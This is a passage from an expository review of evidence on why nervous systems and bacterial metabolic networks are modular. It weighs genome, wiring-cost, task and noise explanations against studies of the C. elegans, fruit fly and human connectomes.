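| Both | 0.491 | 0.258 |

For the combined network, the difference is about 15 times the standard deviation among the shuffled networks. The gap junctions have the highest Q but exceed their baseline by the least, probably because they are sparse.

The number of modules is less certain. Pan and colleagues found six with one algorithm and three with another. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* divided a newer wiring diagram, which includes the muscles, into ten modules, and notes that the boundaries depend on the algorithm and an arbitrary setting. Still, the worm is clearly more modular than expected by chance, so a shortage of space in the genome is not necessary for modularity. Such a shortage could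 contribute in larger brains, though.

Supporters of the genome explanation can reply that the worm's genome doesn't contain a list of connections either. It encodes rules for building the nervous system, and those rules might produce modules whether or not the genome has room for a list.

Kim and Kaiser (2014), in *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome*, found evidence of such rules. They rewired the worm's network at random while keeping its modularity and each neuron's number of connections, then compressed both versions with ordinary file-compression software. The real network compressed better. It compressed about as well as networks rewired to be as modular as possible, although it was much less modular than they were. One reason is that its long connections share a few routes. The average neuron connects to 46 per cent of the worm's ganglia (clusters of nerve cells),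 compared with 60 per cent after rewiring. Kim and Kaiser found the same pattern in a human brain network derived from imaging.

The worm's wiring is therefore more regular than its modularity alone would make it, but this regularity may come from geometry. Kim and Kaiser point out that neurons mostly connect to their neighbours and rewiring destroys this pattern. Many of the worm's long connections also form early, while the neurons are still close together.

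Mutation would probably not stop selection from maintaining a list of 9 × 10⁴ bits in a genome with room for it, provided every connection mattered. The list would take up 45,000 letters of DNA. If each letter had a one in 100 million chance of mutating per generation, only about one offspring in 2,200 would inherit a new error in the list, and selection could easily remove such errors.

The reply is stronger if most connections matter very little. In a population of 10,000, chance usually outweighs selection when a mutation changes reproductive success by less than about 0.01 per cent, so harmful mutations would build up in the entries for unimportant connections. Selection can more easily maintain a rule that affects hundreds of connections, because a mutation in it does more harm. This may explain why the worm uses rules, but not why the rules produce modules rather than some other regular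 pattern.

### What the worm's modules correspond to

If shared ancestry shaped the modules, neurons in the same module should be close relatives. Pan and colleagues tested this using the complete record of the cell divisions that produce each of the worm's neurons. Neurons in the same module were only slightly more closely related than neurons in different ones. This counts against the idea that each module consists of the descendants of one founder cell.

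The evidence from gene activity is mixed. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* divided the network into four modules and found that connected neurons had more similar gene activity if they were in the same module than if they were in different ones. The difference was not significant under an earlier division into nine modules.

If the wiring explanation is right, modules should be compact. Many neurons in the same module are close together, but seven of the 15 pairs of modules did not differ significantly in their position along the body. Treating each ganglion as a module gave a Q of only 0.203. Pan and colleagues also found shuffled networks that needed much less wire than the real one, even though signals could travel between neurons in just as few steps. They conclude that saving wire is not the dominant influence on the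 worm's wiring.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They kept every neuron in its place and searched for the network with the best balance between short wires and few steps between neurons. At the best setting, this network's modules matched the real ones for about 77 per cent of neurons. Minimising wire length alone did not produce clear modules. The same method matched about 85 per cent of areas in the macaque cortex, but that network has only two modules, which makes a match easier.

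The two results are compatible, because pressure to save wire can influence a network without making its wiring as short as possible. But Chen and colleagues took the neurons' positions as given. According to Pan and colleagues, earlier work had shown that saving wire largely determines where the worm's neurons are. If so, the positions already contain information about which neurons connect, which makes the modules easier to reproduce. A stricter test would be to predict the positions as well.

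The distance between neurons also complicates the comparison with shuffled networks. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) cites Salova and Kovács, who showed that shuffling which preserves only the number of connections doesn't account for structure caused by spatial constraints. In Pan and colleagues' shuffled networks, a neuron in the head could connect to the tail as easily as to its neighbour. Some of the difference in modularity between the worm and the shuffled networks may therefore come from the worm's tendency to have short connections.

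To test the task explanation, Pan and colleagues examined seven circuits that others had identified by removing neurons and watching how the worm's behaviour changed. These circuits did not each fit into a single module. The circuits for feeding and exploration share no neurons but were spread over the modules in similar proportions, and the worm's food does affect how it moves. Pan and colleagues suggest that the need to process information shaped the modules, mainly because wiring, ancestry and fast communication could not fully account for them. This is weak support for the task explanation, since the structure these factors leave unexplained could have other causes.

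### Bacteria have modules without wires

The chemical reactions in a bacterium also form a network, in which two substances are linked if a reaction turns one into the other. Like the links in a bacterium's signalling networks, these have no length. The genome explanation doesn't apply easily either, because bacteria have genes for the individual enzymes that drive these reactions, which is close to a direct encoding. Modules in these networks therefore need a different explanation. The task explanation predicts that modules should be more common in species whose surroundings vary.

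Parter, Kashtan and Alon tested this in 2007, in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. They ranked 117 species by how variable their habitats were, from bacteria that live only inside a host to those that live in soil. Modularity rose with variability (correlation 0.63). Modules in species from variable habitats usually corresponded to a single metabolic function, while those in species from constant habitats tended to mix several.

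Two related bacteria show how a constant habitat might merge modules. *E. coli* moves between animals' guts and the outside world. It has separate pathways for making histidine and purines, and both pathways can produce a substance called AICAR. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and constantly makes histidine for them. Its purine pathway can therefore rely on AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two pathways have partly fused.

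The main difficulty is that bacteria in variable habitats also have larger networks. Parter, Kashtan and Alon used a version of Q meant to allow for size. When they also removed the remaining effect of size statistically, the correlation between variability and modularity fell to 0.24. Variability then accounted for about 6 per cent of the remaining differences in modularity, compared with 40 per cent before.

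*Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (Zhou and Nakhleh, 2012) found that size mattered even more. Across 1,021 species, modularity had a 0.85 correlation with the number of enzymes after the usual adjustment. In 16 groups of species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat made a significant difference to modularity in only four. Zhou and Nakhleh also point out that cause and effect could run the other way, with modular bacteria spreading into more kinds of habitat.

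One of their comparisons does favour the task explanation. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen had more modular networks than those that always need it, although the two groups did not differ significantly in their number of enzymes. But the modules did not correspond well to biological functions.

The original correlation also depended on incomplete data. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the same species. The correlation was 0.31 with an early database of reactions and −0.03 with an updated one. The update added the most to the networks of species from the most constant habitats, often as whole new pathways. In the other species, more of the new links joined substances already in the network, which tended to make the networks less modular.

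Takemoto doesn't rule out an effect of habitat, because six broad categories may be a poor measure of how much a bacterium's surroundings vary. The categories also don't show whether the surroundings vary in a modular way, as Kashtan and Alon's hypothesis requires. So far, comparisons between species provide little support for the hypothesis.

A simulation better supports a different version of the task explanation, in which a network must meet several demands at once. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) generated random metabolic networks with as many reactions as *E. coli*. Each network had to be able to make everything a cell needs for growth when given any single food from a chosen set. They increased the size of this set up to 89 foods. They counted reactions as a module if their rates could change only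 in fixed proportion to one another.

Networks that could live on more foods had more modules, and more of their reactions belonged to a module. Size can't explain this, because the number of reactions stayed the same. Selection for faster adaptation can't either, because the program did not simulate a history of changing goals. However, a simple chain of reactions can count as a module under the study's definition, so the result doesn't show that Q would rise. *E. coli* was also more modular than the most versatile random networks, so other causes probably contribute.

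### Wire and distance in larger brains

In *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, Rubinov (2016) tested the wiring explanation on maps of the nerve bundles between brain areas in mice and fruit flies. Rubinov generated networks that shared particular properties with the real ones but were otherwise randomly connected, then scored how well their modules matched the real modules, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

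| Generated network | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| As little wire as possible | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| As much wire as the real brain | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Built to match the real modules | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A realistic amount of wire therefore doesn't determine the modules by itself. But the extra wire in the generated networks was placed at random, whereas natural selection would favour long connections that improve performance. Rubinov's result is evidence against total wire length as a complete explanation, but not against a penalty on connections that acts together with the demands of a task.

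A human brain saves wire in a way that modularity doesn't explain. In Kim and Kaiser's comparison, the real network had less wire than rewired networks with the same modularity. Each small region connected to 12 per cent of the brain's areas on average, compared with 31 per cent after rewiring. Bundles of fibres that follow the same route would produce this pattern. They would save wire and need fewer instructions to build, so the result doesn't distinguish the wiring explanation from the genome explanation.

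Comparing brains with a machine has a similar problem. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* found modules within modules on four levels in both the worm's nervous system and a computer chip, and on two or three levels in human brain networks. A chip has no genome, but its engineers both try to save wire and design it in blocks, so the comparison can't show which of these made it modular.

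Recent maps of the fruit fly's brain include individual neurons. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (2025) reports a Q of 0.65 for a network of about 116,000 neurons and 3.7 million links. The first section's formula for random networks gives about 0.10 for that size and density, so sparse wiring can't explain the score. However, the formula doesn't account for the distance between neurons, and it assumes that all neurons have similar numbers of connections.

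The same work gives a Q of about 0.92 for human brains. If the genome explanation is right, larger brains should score higher, but this comparison isn't a fair test because the human networks come from imaging and their units are small blocks of tissue rather than neurons. Q was only 0.26 in Kim and Kaiser's human network, which used larger blocks and a fixed division into 66 anatomical areas.

The fly's modules also don't fit a simple version of the wiring explanation. *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome* (2024) looked for groups of neurons among which signals tend to circulate, using only the connections and not the neurons' positions. Many of these groups linked distant neurons across the brain. The groups on the left mirrored those on the right. Developmental rules that apply to both sides would produce this symmetry, but so would selection for the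 same tasks on both sides.

The fly's modules are not cleanly separate either. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* found that about 30 per cent of the neurons form a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that also connect densely to one another. Some may combine signals from many sources or broadcast signals widely.

### Circuits built before experience

Much of a brain's large-scale wiring forms without learning. Kim and Kaiser cite an experiment in which blocking the release of the chemicals that neurons use to signal had little effect on the layers of the cortex or the connections between its areas. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in developing fish. Once activity returned, the fish could swim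 and respond appropriately to what they saw.

Modules in these circuits therefore can't depend entirely on an animal's own experience. This weakens versions of the task and noise explanations that rely on learning during life. But selection for particular tasks, economical wiring or robustness could have shaped the rules of development over many generations, so early circuits don't specifically support the genome explanation.

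Rules based on cell type can produce tightly connected groups in at least one brain. *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) modelled a signal moving at random along the connections of a male fruit fly's nervous system, where a group of neurons with few exits traps the signal for a long time. The researchers kept each connection's starting neuron but picked a new target at random from the targets of connections between the same two cell types. For connections of at least five synapses, a trap of 11 to 13 neurons reappeared in two of three attempts. It did not reappear when they used broader classes of cell.

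This suggests that some groups come from rules about which cell types connect, rather than from a plan for each neuron. But the traps are tiny, and biologists define a fly's cell types partly by their connections. Redrawing connections within types may therefore preserve some of the structure the test is meant to explain.

Lachi, Zador and colleagues asked whether such rules work better if they leave some wiring to chance. In their model, the genome specifies the mean and variance of the connection strength for each pair of cell types. The program draws each weight at random from the distribution for its pair, so the same genome produces a different network each time. With 128 neurons in each of two layers and 16 cell types per layer, the genome needs 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 values instead of 16,384 weights.

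They compared this random model with the laboratory's earlier one, in which a genome always produces the same network. On handwritten digits and photographs, the earlier model did better before training when compression was mild, and the random model did better when compression was strong. In simulated walking tasks, the random model's performance fell sharply with fewer than about 16 cell types.

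Randomness also produced useful variety. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from one genome and tested them on a simulated four-legged animal, with normal legs and with longer ones. Performance varied widely among the networks at both leg lengths. In an unpredictable environment, such variety makes it more likely that some individuals will survive.

This model's randomness is construction noise, which produced modules in Høverstad's simulations. But Lachi and colleagues tested performance rather than modularity, and the example of 40 neurons showed that rules connecting cell types need not produce separate modules. Real construction noise also varies between species. According to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, more than 75 per cent of the worm's synapses are reproducible from one animal to another. The worm therefore has modules even though its construction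 is fairly precise, although even this much variation might matter.

### Unreliable neurons

Brains have operating noise. When an animal sees the same image many times, a neuron in its visual cortex fires a different number of times each time, and the variance of this count typically grows roughly in proportion to its average. Individual synapses are also unreliable, with Chen and colleagues citing failure rates between 50 and 90 per cent.

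Synaptic failure alone can produce noise that grows with activity. Suppose a synapse fails 70 per cent of the time, independently for each incoming signal. Out of 100 signals, it passes on an average of 30, with a variance of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21. Out of 200, it passes on an average of 60, with a variance of 42. The variance is always 0.7 times the average. Noise of this kind favoured separate channels in some of the trained networks.

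Brains therefore meet one of the conditions of the noise explanation, but noise could also work against modules. Chen and colleagues argue that noise favours networks in which signals pass through few neurons, since every step can add errors. Shortcuts between modules reduce the number of steps. Whether noise favours modules overall should depend on how often they need to exchange information.

Kim and Kaiser found that signals in both the worm and the human brain need more steps to cross the network than they would in rewired networks with the same modularity. They suggest that having fewer shortcuts reduces interference between modules. This fits the noise explanation, but saving wire would also remove long shortcuts.

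A direct test would compare nervous systems that differ in reliability but have similar sizes, tasks and wiring costs. This would be difficult because animals can compensate for unreliable synapses by using more of them or by averaging over time. Researchers would need to measure the errors that remain in each circuit's output, then check whether circuits with more errors have fewer connections between modules.
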